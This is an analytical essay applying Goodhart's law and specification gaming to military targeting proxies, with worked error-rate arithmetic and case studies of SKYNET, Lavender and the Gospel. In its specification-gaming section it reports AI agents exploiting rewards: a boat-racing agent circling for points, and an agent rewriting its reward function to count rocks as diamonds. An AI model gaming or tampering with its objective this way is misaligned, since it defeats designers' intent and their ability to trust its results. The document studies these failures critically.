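# Goodhart effects and specification gaming in lethal targeting criteria

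## What is a targeting proxy, and what are the four Goodhart effects?

The law of war lets an armed force attack enemy fighters and forbids it to attack civilians. When two uniformed armies meet, soldiers can usually tell fighters from civilians by their uniforms. In many modern wars, though, at least one side fights without uniforms, among civilians who dress and live the same way. The opposing force then decides whom to strike based on signs such as how people move, whom they phone, where they are, what they carry, or a score that software computes from these. Each such sign is a targeting proxy, an observable stand-in for a fact that the force cannot observe.

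People outside the military have studied the ways proxies fail. Economists use the name Goodhart's law for the tendency of a good measure to stop tracking what it measures once people use it to guide decisions. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, have divided the law into four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They also study a related failure, specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the wording of its objective but misses the purpose. This vocabulary comes from work on exam scores, bounties and video games. How well it applies to choosing whom to kill depends first on what a targeting proxy stands in for.

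### What the law asks and what sensors show

The legal starting point is the principle of distinction, set out in Article 48 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. It obliges the parties to a war to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants and to direct their operations only against military objectives. *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Melzer, 2009) explains how the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reads that principle when fighters and civilians mix. On this reading, a person in a civil war or an insurgency becomes a lawful target in one of two ways. A member of an organised armed group whose continuing job there is to fight has a "continuous combat function", and the other side may attack him for as long as he keeps it. Anyone else outside the state's forces is a civilian, whom the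 other side may attack only during a specific act of direct participation in hostilities, including the preparation for the act and the journey there and back. *Totality of the Circumstances* (2017), a US Marine Corps lawyer's examination of the American law-of-war manual, summarises the ICRC's position in the same two scenarios.

An act counts as direct participation only if it passes three tests. It must be likely to harm one side's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected objects. The link between the act and the harm must be direct. The act must also be designed to cause that harm in support of one party and against another. If doubt remains, the attacker must presume that the person is protected. The guidance is not binding. It gives the ICRC's own view, formed after five meetings of forty to fifty experts who did not all agree, but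 it shows what kind of fact matters under the law.

A camera cannot record what any of these tests requires. Likely harm lies in the future, directness is a judgment about causes, and aim depends on the person's purpose. A man digging beside a road at night may be laying a mine or mending a pipe, and the two look much alike from a few kilometres up. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), which defends the legality of autonomous weapons, acknowledges that acting as a lookout, calling in mortar fire by mobile phone, carrying supplies to a fighting unit and laying a roadside bomb can all count as direct participation and are all hard to detect. A continuous combat function is even harder to see, because a person holds that role for months, including the days when he farms.

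So the force relies instead on movement, contacts, place and appearance. How much it must guess from these signs varies a good deal. *Bombs, Bots* argues that in wars without uniforms the law often requires soldiers to hold their fire until a person does something violent, such as pointing a weapon at them. An act like that is very nearly what the legal test requires, so soldiers have little to guess. They must guess more when the force wants to strike people who are not fighting at that moment, such as those who are asleep, driving or meeting friends.

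A wrong guess is not automatically a crime because, according to the same article, the law judges a commander on the information reasonably available at the time. That rule came out of the trials after the Second World War. A proxy can therefore fail badly while everyone who used it stays within the law. The discussion below covers proxy failures whether or not anyone is to blame.

### Three ways of choosing a target

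In a strike on a named person, the force has picked out an individual in advance, but it still relies on proxies. The file on the person may be wrong about what he does, and someone else may be carrying the phone or riding in the car that the aircraft follows. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, in a lecture at UCLA, called these "personality" strikes and gave as his example the killing of the American-born Anwar al-Awlaki in Yemen in 2011. The best-known argument about them is whether the rules of war or those of policing apply outside a war zone. Enemark describes it as a dispute between two moralities of state violence, one that permits the killing and one that treats it as homicide.

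Signature strikes target groups of men who bear "defining characteristics associated with terrorist activity" and whose identities the attacker does not know, according to the usual definition quoted in *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (2012), an Opinio Juris notice of a paper by Heller. Scott Englund, a critic of the tactic, gives two examples of what a signature might be: carrying weapons at a place that terrorists are known to frequent, or communicating with known terrorists. The decision to strike depends almost entirely on this proxy, because no file exists to check it against.

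Target-generation systems are software that scores or lists people or places as possible targets for humans to approve. They are a type of what Blanchard and Bruun (2025) call decision support systems in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*. Such tools can filter and flag information, forecast events such as troop movements, or recommend an action. Unlike an autonomous weapon, which selects a target and applies force without further human input, they do harm only when a person acts on a false identification. This safeguard depends on the person's attention, and Blanchard and Bruun warn that automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output, can turn the human into a passive approver.

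### Goodhart's law

In July 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, presented work on British monetary management at a conference in Sydney. The Reserve Bank of Australia published the conference papers the next year and credits one of his with the first reference to what became Goodhart's law. He wrote that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) repeats Goodhart's original sentence unchanged and applies it to prediction software.

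The sentence does not explain why the regularity collapses, which can happen for several reasons. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates them, building on an earlier essay by Scott Garrabrant. In its model, a regulator, meaning whoever uses the proxy, selects from a collection of possible states. Each state has a true value on the regulator's goal, G, and a value on a proxy, M. The regulator cannot see G, so it picks a threshold c and accepts every state for which M ≥ c.

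In targeting, the states are people or buildings, G is how closely each one actually matches what the force is looking for, and the strike list contains every person or building with M ≥ c. Manheim and Garrabrant were not writing about targeting, but the arithmetic is the same whether a high score gets someone into a university or onto a strike list. The two cases differ in who is harmed by a mistake.

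### Regressional and extremal effects: selection is enough

*Regressional Goodhart* is the plainest of the effects. When a force selects on an imperfect proxy, it also selects for the proxy's error. The simple model is

M = G + noise,

where the noise follows a bell curve and has nothing to do with G. A high M may come from a high G, from a lucky draw of noise, or from some of each, so the people at the top of the list tend to have both.

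Some numbers make it concrete. Let the average of G and the average of the noise both be 0, and let each have a variance of 1, so that they are equally spread out. The best estimate of G for someone with score m is then

m × (variance of G) ÷ (variance of G + variance of noise) = m × 1/2.

If a person scores 3 above average, the best estimate is that they are only 1.5 above average on the goal and the other 1.5 is noise. Individuals scatter around this estimate, and about one person in sixty with a score of 3 is below average on the goal. If the noise had three times the variance of the goal, the best estimate would be a quarter of the score instead of half, or 0.75 for a score of 3.

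*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of a coach who drafts basketball players on height alone. The coach will get a better team than by drafting at random, but will still be disappointed, because height is only part of what makes a good player. The remedy in principle is to shrink each score towards the average by the right fraction. In the model above, this leaves the ranking unchanged, but each person's expected G is only half their original score. A force that wanted an expected G of 3 and set its threshold at a score of 3 should have set it at 6, and only about one person in 90,000 in this population scores that high.

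Manheim and Garrabrant stress that every inexact measure produces this effect. It is fairly mild, at least when the goal value and the noise follow bell curves, because a higher score then always predicts a higher goal value. But if the noise occasionally takes enormous values, the highest scores come almost entirely from noise, and stricter selection can bring the expected goal value back down towards the average.

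*Extremal Goodhart* happens when someone uses a proxy outside the conditions in which it tracked the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant relate it to out-of-sample prediction in statistics and describe two ways it arises.

In model insufficiency, a single relationship holds everywhere, but the regulator has learned a simplified version that is accurate only near the cases already observed. Suppose the true relationship is G = M − M²/100 and every observed case had M between 0 and 5. In that range the squared term subtracts at most 0.25, so the rule "G equals M" works well. If the regulator then selects cases with M around 50, the rule predicts a goal value of about 50, but the true value is about 25. At M = 100, the true value is 0.

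In a regime change, the relationship between the proxy M and the goal G differs from one region to another. In a simple model, G = M + x up to some boundary a, and G = M + y beyond it. An observer who has only seen cases below the boundary can learn x perfectly and know nothing about y. For example, a wind gauge in a storm tracks the wind, and hence the damage, up to the speed it was built for. Beyond that speed the gauge may read low, so the damage can be worse than people would expect from the lower readings.

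An extremal failure may leave no trace in the data the force already has, whereas regressional error is present in the first batch of cases, and anyone who checks that batch can measure it. Demski and Garrabrant note that a proxy can look sound under weak optimisation and then behave quite differently once optimisation is strong enough to enter a new domain.

Both of these effects need only selection, meaning that the force picks as targets whatever scores above a threshold. They can occur even if nobody has changed anything beforehand and the other side doesn't know the proxy exists.

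### Causal effects: the user intervenes

*Causal Goodhart* occurs when the proxy's user acts in a way that changes the link between proxy and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a developer who maps the wind speeds in a valley and builds windmills according to the map. Enough windmills slow the wind, so the map is no longer accurate. This can happen even if the developer had no misunderstanding or uncertainty. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of umbrellas, which are correlated with rain, though carrying one will not end a drought.

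There are three versions, depending on where the intervention lands.

In a shared cause intervention, one factor drives both the goal and the proxy, and the user acts on that factor. Manheim and Garrabrant describe students who take two tests whose scores are normally correlated. A teacher then drills the whole class in general test-taking skill. Scores on both tests may rise, so the drilling may have done some good. But the scores were correlated partly because some students had this skill and others lacked it. Now that every student has it, one test predicts the other less well.

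In an intermediary intervention, the goal affects the proxy through an intermediate variable, and the user acts on that variable. For example, a doctor may want to clear a patient's infection and judge progress by the thermometer. Infection causes fever, which raises the reading. If the doctor prescribes a drug that lowers the fever, the reading returns to normal whether or not the infection has gone, so the doctor can no longer use it to judge whether the patient is infected.

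Metric manipulation is the crudest version, in which the user sets the proxy directly. A teacher who wants a better class but alters the marks in the register raises M without changing G.

Garrabrant's original essay gives a test for telling causal failures from the others. Causal failures disappear if the user only selects cases that already have a high proxy value and does not act to produce one. The test matters in war because a force that strikes on a proxy both selects and intervenes. It chooses people from the existing population and kills some of them, which changes the population it searches the next day.

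### Adversarial effects: somebody else acts

*Adversarial Goodhart* occurs when another agent with its own aims exploits or distorts the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant divide it by whether the regulator has set up a reward.

When there is no reward, the effect is called adversarial misalignment. For example, an employer might screen job applications by counting keywords, while a recruiter earns a commission on every weak candidate placed. The recruiter can submit weak candidates whose CVs already contain many keywords, and the employer's filter will select them. In the formal model, the regulator's proxy is M = G + X, where G is the regulator's goal and X is whatever else the proxy picks up. The agent knows this and favours cases that score high on its own goal multiplied by X. Across all cases, that product may be no guide to the agent's goal. But X tends to be high among the cases the regulator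 selects, which makes the product a good guide there.

Hennessy and Goodhart calculated how much a prediction is distorted when people alter the evidence behind it. In their model, a statistician fits a prediction formula to honest data and publishes it. People who want a higher prediction then change the features the formula uses, at a known cost. With the simplest cost function, a person shifts each feature by its weight in the formula divided by the cost. If two features have weights 0.6 and 0.2 and the cost is 1, the shifts are 0.6 and 0.2, and the prediction rises by 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40. People have the most reason to fake the feature with the largest weight, which accounts for nine-tenths of the rise in this example.

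A statistician who knows the cost can subtract 0.40 from everyone's prediction, because everyone has shifted by the same amount. Hennessy and Goodhart cite earlier work in which people shift by different amounts, and there no correction removes the whole bias. The people a targeting force scores differ enormously in this respect, since a fighter has a reason to change what the sensors detect, while a farmer may not know that he has a score. They also want low scores rather than high ones.

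When the regulator does offer a reward, the result is a cobra effect. The name comes from a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which the British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect it, until there were more snakes than before. Formally, the reward adds the regulator's proxy, M, to the agent's existing goal. The agent then finds a way to raise M that the regulator had not thought of, such as farming snakes. The people who produce a cobra effect are usually those the regulator pays, and they need not be hostile to it.

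Demski and Garrabrant suggest that as optimisation grows stronger, the four effects tend to appear in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. They are describing computer systems that search ever larger spaces. That order fits war poorly, because an enemy is present from the start and has a strong reason to study how the other side picks its targets.

### Specification gaming

The AI literature also calls trouble with proxies "specification gaming". Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in an article of that name, define it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Their human example is a student who gets the right answers by copying somebody else's homework but learns nothing.

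Their best-known machine example is a boat race in the computer game Coast Runners. A reinforcement learning agent, a program that tries actions and learns to repeat whatever brings it reward, steered the boat. Its designers wanted it to finish the course as fast as possible, and to encourage this they rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the track. The agent learned to drive in circles and hit the same few blocks repeatedly, which brought more reward than finishing. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the fault lay in how the designers had specified the task, not in the learning algorithm, and that a better algorithm makes this kind of fault worse because a weaker one might never have found the loophole.

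Krakovna and Kumar (2019), in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, tried to fit such failures into the four effects. They start from three descriptions of what a system is for. The ideal specification is what the designers really want. The design specification is the objective they wrote down. The revealed specification is the objective an observer would infer from what the system does. In targeting, these would be the rule "strike only lawful targets", the written criteria, and the policy an observer could infer from the record of strikes.

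Krakovna and Kumar classify problems between the ideal and the design as regressional or extremal. Error is regressional when it arises because any workable formalism can only approximate what people want, and extremal when it comes from a poorly chosen objective within the formalism. They class specification gaming as extremal, by change of regime. Following the track was a good way to earn reward among the strategies the designers had pictured, but circling was not one of them. They also class side effects as extremal, by model insufficiency. If a robot's objective does not mention the vase, plans that break it score the same as plans that spare it.

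Tampering falls between the design and the behaviour, and they class it as causal. The agent acts on something that affects the reward other than through the goal. In one test environment, where the task was to deliver diamonds, an agent could change the reward function so that it rewarded rocks. This increased the agent's reward but not the number of diamonds.

Adversarial Goodhart has no settled place in the scheme. Krakovna and Kumar reason that an adversary can use any gap between goal and proxy, so the effect may appear almost anywhere in it. They are also unsure whether they have drawn the border between regressional and extremal Goodhart correctly. The scheme suits a machine in a game, where the designers and the agent are the only parties. The lack of a settled place for adversarial Goodhart is a serious problem for targeting, because targeting criteria exist only because there is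 an adversary.

### Two levels of proxy, and who is optimising

Armed forces use proxies for two different decisions. A *person-level criterion* helps decide whether the force may strike one person or building. Its goal is a fact about that target, such as "this man is a lawful target". A *campaign-level count*, such as enemies killed or targets produced per day, helps judge how the war is going. Its goal is something like "the enemy is weakened".

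In Blanchard and Bruun's condensed outline of the targeting cycle, a force sets its objectives, identifies targets and draws up lists, carries out the attacks, and assesses the effect. Person-level criteria are used in the middle two phases, and counts are used mostly to set objectives and assess effects. The phases overlap and feed back into one another, so a disappointing count can lead to pressure to put more names on the list.

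A proxy can work at one level and fail at the other, so evidence that it works at one doesn't show that it works at both. A force may have killed only fighters and still not have weakened the enemy, because the enemy recruits faster than it loses people. It is also possible that the enemy is collapsing even though a good share of the dead were farmers.

With either kind, the main question is who is optimising and how hard. Optimisation pressure is the effort that people or machines put into raising a proxy, whether by selecting on it or by acting on it. The optimiser may be a model (software whose training adjusts it to score well on past examples), an analyst who searches the records for people who fit the criteria, or a command that rewards its units for raising a number. The same written criterion can be under very different pressure depending on who uses it and how. An analyst who checks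 it against one man reported by a patrol is hardly selecting, whereas a program that scores a million people and passes on the top thousand is selecting very hard.

Who the adversary might be also depends on who the optimiser is. At the person level, the force is the regulator, and the other agents are the enemy, informers and civilians under surveillance. At the campaign level, the high command is the regulator, and its own soldiers and officers are the agents who may raise the number without serving the goal.

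In literal application, a soldier or a program applies a criterion exactly as written, without the judgment its drafters assumed would go with it. This can kill the wrong person even when nobody is optimising for the proxy. It can look like specification gaming, because in both cases the wording is satisfied but the purpose is not achieved. However, literal application involves no search for a loophole, and Goodhart's law does not by itself explain it, because the law concerns measures under pressure.

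## Why does a longer target list contain more mistakes?

Regressional Goodhart needs less pressure than the other effects. It occurs when a force ranks people by an imperfect score and takes those at the top, because some of them will be there through error in the score. A longer list would contain more mistakes even at a constant error rate. If 10 per cent of names were wrong, a list of 1,000 would contain 100 mistakes and a list of 2,000 would contain 200. The rate usually rises too, because the names a force adds to lengthen its list score lower than those already on it.

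### A worked example

In an invented territory, 15,000 of the 500,000 adults (3 per cent) are fighters. Software gives every adult a score. Civilians' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0, and fighters' scores follow one with an average of 2. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of each group score within 1 of their group's average. This is the earlier model of a goal value plus noise, except that the goal value can only be 0 (civilian) or 2 (fighter). If a civilian scores 3, the whole score is therefore noise.

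The score is fairly good. A randomly chosen fighter scores higher than a randomly chosen civilian about 92 times in 100.

The force lists everyone who scores above a threshold. At a threshold of 3, a civilian has a 0.135 per cent chance of scoring high enough, which puts about 655 of the 485,000 civilians on the list. A fighter has a 15.9 per cent chance, which puts about 2,380 of the 15,000 fighters on it. The list then has about 3,000 names, and its precision, the share of those listed who really are fighters, is 78 per cent. The same sum for four thresholds gives this:

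| Threshold | Names on the list | Fighters | Civilians | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 1,115 | 1,002 | 113 | 90% |
| 3 | 3,035 | 2,380 | 655 | 78% |
| 2.5 | 7,640 | 4,628 | 3,012 | 61% |
| 2 | 18,534 | 7,500 | 11,034 | 40% |

The names added by lowering the threshold include a higher share of civilians than the averages in the last column indicate. Lowering it from 2.5 to 2 adds about 10,900 people, about 8,000 of them civilians. Someone who scores exactly 3.5 has an 82 per cent chance of being a fighter, compared with 19 per cent for someone who scores exactly 2.

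At the threshold of 2, six in ten people on the list are civilians, even though the software wrongly flags only 2.3 per cent of civilians. The territory has 32 civilians for every fighter, so 2.3 per cent of the civilians is more people than the half of the fighters that the software flags. This is easy to miss because the software's makers could truthfully describe it as right about more than 97 per cent of civilians.

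The base rate, the share of true targets in the whole population, therefore matters as much as the quality of the score. If only 500 of the 500,000 adults were fighters, the same score and threshold of 3 would list about 750 people, only about 80 of them fighters. Precision would drop from 78 per cent to about 10 per cent without any change in the software.

Now suppose the force starts with the threshold at 3.5. Analysts check a sample of the list and correctly find that 10 per cent of the names are mistakes. Headquarters then asks for a list of 7,600 names, and the staff lower the threshold to 2.5 to supply it. If they still assume an error rate of 10 per cent, they expect about 760 civilians on the new list, but it has about 3,000. Nobody has falsified anything. An error rate applies only to the score, threshold and population for which it was measured, so the force has to measure it again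 when any of them changes.

### Asking for more names loosens the selection

The arithmetic above suggests the opposite of the usual account of Goodhart's law, in which the problem comes from optimizing a measure too hard. What follows is an inference from that arithmetic, and neither the officials nor the reporters quoted below make this argument.

When commanders demand more names, the force has to select less strictly on the person-level score, so the list contains more mistakes. A force that sets its threshold at 3.5 takes about one adult in 450, while one that sets it at 2 takes one in 27. A very high score still overstates how sure the force should be, which is the regressional effect, but people with such scores are still the most likely in the population to be correct targets.

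The growing pressure is to raise the number of targets the system produces across the campaign. A command may treat that number as a sign that the war is going well, and the easiest way to raise it is to lower the threshold. In the example, lowering the threshold from 2.5 to 2 makes the list 2.4 times as long but puts only 1.6 times as many fighters on it, so a command that looks only at the list's length would overestimate its progress.

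So the person-level error is regressional, and a Goodhart problem one level up makes it worse. As long as higher scores mean better odds, it would be wrong to blame the software for being "over-optimised". That condition doesn't always hold, as the last part of this section explains.

### SKYNET: a small error rate and 55 million phones

The US National Security Agency (NSA) tested its SKYNET program on a population where true targets were extremely rare. The NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), a June 2012 slide presentation leaked by Edward Snowden and published by the news site The Intercept, describes a search for couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The agency started from the phones of a few known couriers and looked for other phones whose users "behave similarly". It used only metadata, the records of when and where a phone connects and to whom, and deliberately did not follow chains of calls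 outward from known suspects. The search covered about 55 million phone identities that had appeared in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan and Afghanistan.

The analysts described each phone by about 80 features of its travel and use. Known couriers, for example, connected to more different cell towers than typical Pakistani users did. The analysts had seven couriers with which to test the method. They hid one, trained the software on the other six, and compared the hidden courier's score with those of 100,000 phones drawn at random, which they assumed belonged to people who were not couriers. They repeated this for each of the other couriers.

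A simple method that compared every phone with the average courier had to flag at least 20 per cent of the random phones to catch half of the couriers. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, flagged only 0.18 per cent of the random phones when its threshold was set to catch half of the couriers.

In a population of 55 million, a false positive rate of 0.18 per cent would wrongly flag 99,000 phones. Nobody outside the agency knows how many couriers there were, but if there were 1,000, the same threshold would catch 500 of them, and about one phone in 200 on the list would be a courier's. Mic's *The NSA's Skynet Is Sounding More and More Like the Skynet* reports that George Danezis, a professor of security at University College London, made the same objection, saying that even this low rate would class thousands of innocent people as terrorists.

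The analysts then added more training examples. They searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", collected the phone numbers in the matching reports, and kept the mobile phones with "interesting" travel patterns. The false-alarm rate fell to 0.008 per cent, or about 4,400 phones in 55 million. With the same invented 1,000 couriers, about one name in ten would now be right. Part of the gain may be circular, because the analysts chose the new examples partly by travel patterns, which the software also uses to score phones. A second measure, based on how near the top each hidden courier ranked, got slightly worse with the extra data.

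The NSA's analysts looked at the very top of the ranking, and the figures of 99,000 and 4,400 phones should not be read as the number the agency planned to act on. Of the 500 highest-scoring phones, 21 were already "tasked", meaning that the agency was already monitoring them, and 6 of those were in the top 100. A random ranking would have put fewer than one, on average, in either group. The analysts took this as a sign that they were on the right track, and it does show that the ranking was far better than random. The other 479 phones in the top 500 might have belonged to undiscovered couriers or to people who travelled a lot.

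One of the high scorers was Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whose phone scored highest among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* (Christian Grothoff and J. M. Porup, Ars Technica, 2016) describes him as the program's highest-rated target overall, which goes further than the slide. The slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood and notes that he works for Al Jazeera. *U.S. Government Designated Prominent Al Jazeera Journalist as Member of Al Qaeda*, an Intercept article republished by ZNetwork, describes his career reporting on the Taliban and al-Qaeda, including an interview with Osama bin Laden. According to SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET*, Zaidan has "absolutely" denied belonging to either group.

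The usual reading is that the software mistook a reporter for a courier, but officials may have made the same error. The slide also gives Zaidan's number on a terrorism watch list. If officials put him there because he met al-Qaeda's leaders, the watch list and the score share that error, and their agreement confirms nothing. The 21 phones the agency was already monitoring raise the same doubt. They are good evidence only if the agency had sound reasons to monitor them that did not depend on the kind of behaviour SKYNET measures.

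Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, made two criticisms in the Ars Technica article, and Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* repeated them. He said there were very few known terrorists to train and test on, and that if the agency used the same records for both, its estimate of the error rate was worthless. The second criticism largely doesn't apply, because according to the slides the analysts hid each courier before scoring him. The first is harder to dismiss, because with only seven couriers, a miss rate of "half" means three or four missed phones, and a different result for one phone would move it by 14 percentage points.

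The purpose of the score is also disputed. Gerwitz (2016), in *Bureaucratic Agency*, called the Ars Technica headline sensationalist and pointed to a more sceptical Guardian article, which described the approach as fairly normal for sifting data. A second presentation among The Intercept's *SKYNET* documents lists a stage of "analytic triage", which suggests that analysts sorted the results before anyone acted on them. No published evidence connects any strike to a SKYNET score, and Mic noted that what happened to the results is unknown. A US judge dismissed a related lawsuit after the government claimed that hearing it would expose state secrets.

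Whether an error rate is acceptable depends on what the list is for. An agency choosing phones to monitor might be very satisfied with a list on which one phone in ten belongs to a courier, but the same list would be indefensible as a list of people to kill.

### Lavender: where the bar was set

Reporters have described a score that fed directly into strikes in Gaza. The main source is *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation by the magazines +972 and Local Call that the AI Incident Database has reproduced. It draws on the accounts of six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war after October 7, 2023 and had used AI to generate targets. The Israeli army disputes much of what they said.

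Before the war, according to these officers, the army used the term "human target" only for senior commanders, whom it could kill at home even with civilians nearby. An officer had to cross-check the evidence against each one, which was manageable for a few dozen people. After October 7, the army applied the term to every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever his rank. That meant tens of thousands of men, and Israel had not routinely tracked the junior ones.

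Lavender gave almost every resident of Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The system learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad and looked for them in everyone else. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, the commander of the signals intelligence unit 8200, gives examples of features that could raise a rating in such a system, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months.

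Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) adds a likely technical explanation. In February 2023 the unit's head of data science described a tool "for finding new terrorists" that used positive unlabelled learning. The software starts with people the army has already labelled as militants and searches a much larger unlabelled population for people who resemble them. Human Rights Watch believes that the tool was either Lavender or one built on the same technology. The method has no confirmed civilians to learn from, so without checking the names by hand, it is hard to work out how many of the people it flags are civilians.

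A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 and Local Call that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, and that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely enough to include civil defence workers. A score trained on these labels may be good at finding people who resemble the labelled group and still be wrong about who is a fighter. Unlike errors from noise, this error would not shrink with more data labelled the same way, because the software would get better at finding people who fit the flawed labels.

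The army at first used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool. According to the officers, about two weeks into the war intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of its targets by hand and found that Lavender was 90 per cent accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas. The army then gave officers general approval to adopt Lavender's lists. After that, officers checked only whether the target was a man, and one senior officer, identified as B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target.

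The 10 per cent error figure comes from this one sample of 300 names, so chance alone would leave a margin of about three percentage points either way. What the check counted as correct matters more. The investigation describes the check as confirming affiliation with Hamas, but it also describes the 10 per cent as people who were not in the military wing at all. These are different categories, since Hamas also ran the government and employed police, and a policeman could be affiliated with Hamas without belonging to its military wing. On the ICRC's reading, the legal test is narrower still and depends on whether the person's continuing job is to fight.

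The figure may also have missed errors that arose later. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes came from phones, for example when a Hamas member gave his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man". If the checkers asked only whether the named man in the sample belonged to Hamas, they would not have noticed that someone else was carrying his phone.

B. said that on days when the army had too few targets above the usual rating, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and superiors shouted at the staff to bring more. At its peak the system marked about 37,000 people, but the number kept changing with the threshold the staff set. When they defined an operative more broadly, B. said, the system started to mark civil defence workers and police officers.

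This matches the worked example, in which pressure for more targets led to a lower threshold. Another officer described the same pressure at a later stage. Because the number of attacks had fallen, he once decided on his own to add about 1,200 people to a system that tracked when targets were at home.

If the 10 per cent rate had held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 would have been mistakes. But the investigation doesn't give the threshold in use when the staff drew their sample. If it was higher than the one that produced 37,000 names, the true number of mistakes was probably larger, but no one has published the data needed to calculate how much larger. The invented example, where precision fell from 90 to 61 per cent as the list grew sevenfold, shows only that the drop can be large.

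Some of the officers defended the system. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another argued that in war there is no time to build a case against every junior militant, so the army has to accept a margin of error. Both arguments are serious, since grieving soldiers do make mistakes and an army facing tens of thousands of fighters can't investigate each one for weeks. But a commander has to know the margin of error to accept it, and a margin measured before the targeting threshold changed doesn't tell him the current one.

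The officers also differ on how long this lasted. One said the mass bombing of junior men happened only in the first week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs, although the general approval came about two weeks in.

### The Israeli army's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject the central claims. Their fullest public statement is IDF (2024), *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, last updated in October 2026. It describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups in Gaza. The IDF say they regularly update the database and verify its data. They also say it is not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack, and that a person's presence in it cannot be the only ground for identifying him as a target.

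In the statement, the IDF describe several layers of human decision. A trained analyst must identify each target under a binding procedure of the Intelligence Directorate. The procedure uses the law of war's definition of a target, which covers military objects, members of organised armed groups, and people directly taking part in hostilities. An authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification. An operational commander, who must be a different person from the one who identified the target, then decides whether to strike after consulting officers of other professions. The army's rules require a separate assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm for every strike, and forbid strikes on whole categories of people without one. The IDF add that analysts need to combine so much information because Hamas hides its men and equipment among civilians, and that the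 tools make the analysts' work more precise.

In its reply to the Guardian's reporting on Lavender, the IDF denied having any AI that identifies militants or predicts who is one, and said that Lavender was "not a system, but simply a database". It rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

That denial is hard to reconcile with the February 2023 lecture. The lecturer, whom +972 and Local Call call Colonel Yoav, said his unit ranks the results and sets the threshold, which describes a system that assigns scores rather than one that only stores records. Both statements could be true if the lecture was about a different tool. Like the IDF, he also insisted that "people of flesh and blood" make the decisions.

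The army's and the officers' accounts of human review could both be true, because the army describes its rules and the officers describe what they did. A Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, supports parts of both accounts. Three people familiar with the systems confirmed to the Post that Lavender scored people. Analysts took anywhere from three minutes to five hours to vet a recommended target. The rules required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to back up a Lavender prediction, but two people said the army reduced this to one at the start of the war. One soldier said that some poorly trained colleagues in the Gaza division attacked people without any corroboration.

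If an analyst checks each name against a source that does not share the score's errors, the check removes the extra civilians that a lower threshold adds, so the lower threshold mostly just makes more work for the analyst. Checking only whether the voice on the phone is a man's removes very few of them. The dispute about Lavender is largely over which kind of check analysts made, and how often. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, judged that the evidence pointed to speed more than accuracy, but added that nobody can fully test the reports unless the IDF open their systems to outsiders.

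### The Gospel and the target bank

The army's argument that a longer list need not be a worse one is stronger than its denials. In the worked example, suppose better data moves the fighters' average score from 2 to 3 and leaves the civilians' scores unchanged. With the threshold at 3, the list grows from about 3,000 names to about 8,200, and its precision rises from 78 per cent to 92. The rule that longer lists contain a larger share of mistakes applies to a given score, but a better score can make the list both longer and more precise.

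The army makes this case most directly for the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which suggests buildings and other objects, whereas Lavender deals with people. The IDF say that the Gospel combines large amounts of data to suggest objects that might have a military connection, and that an analyst must then examine each suggestion independently. Tal Mimran, a law lecturer who had worked on targeting for the Israeli government, said in OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) that the Gospel imitates what a group of intelligence officers used to do. He said that 20 officers might have produced 50 to 100 targets in 300 days.

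In Ynetnews' 2023 interview *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*, the former chief of staff Aviv Kochavi said that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new targeting directorate and its AI produced 100 a day during the fighting of May 2021. He said the army attacked half of them. He didn't explain what happened to the other half, which reviewers may have rejected or the air force may not have reached. Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy* reports that after October 2023 the directorate tripled its target list and was producing about 150 targets a day.

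Some of this growth surely came from finding real targets. The Post investigation describes software that searched years of satellite pictures for small changes in the ground where Hamas might have buried a rocket launcher and did a week's work in half an hour. An analyst searching the same pictures by eye would have missed some real launchers.

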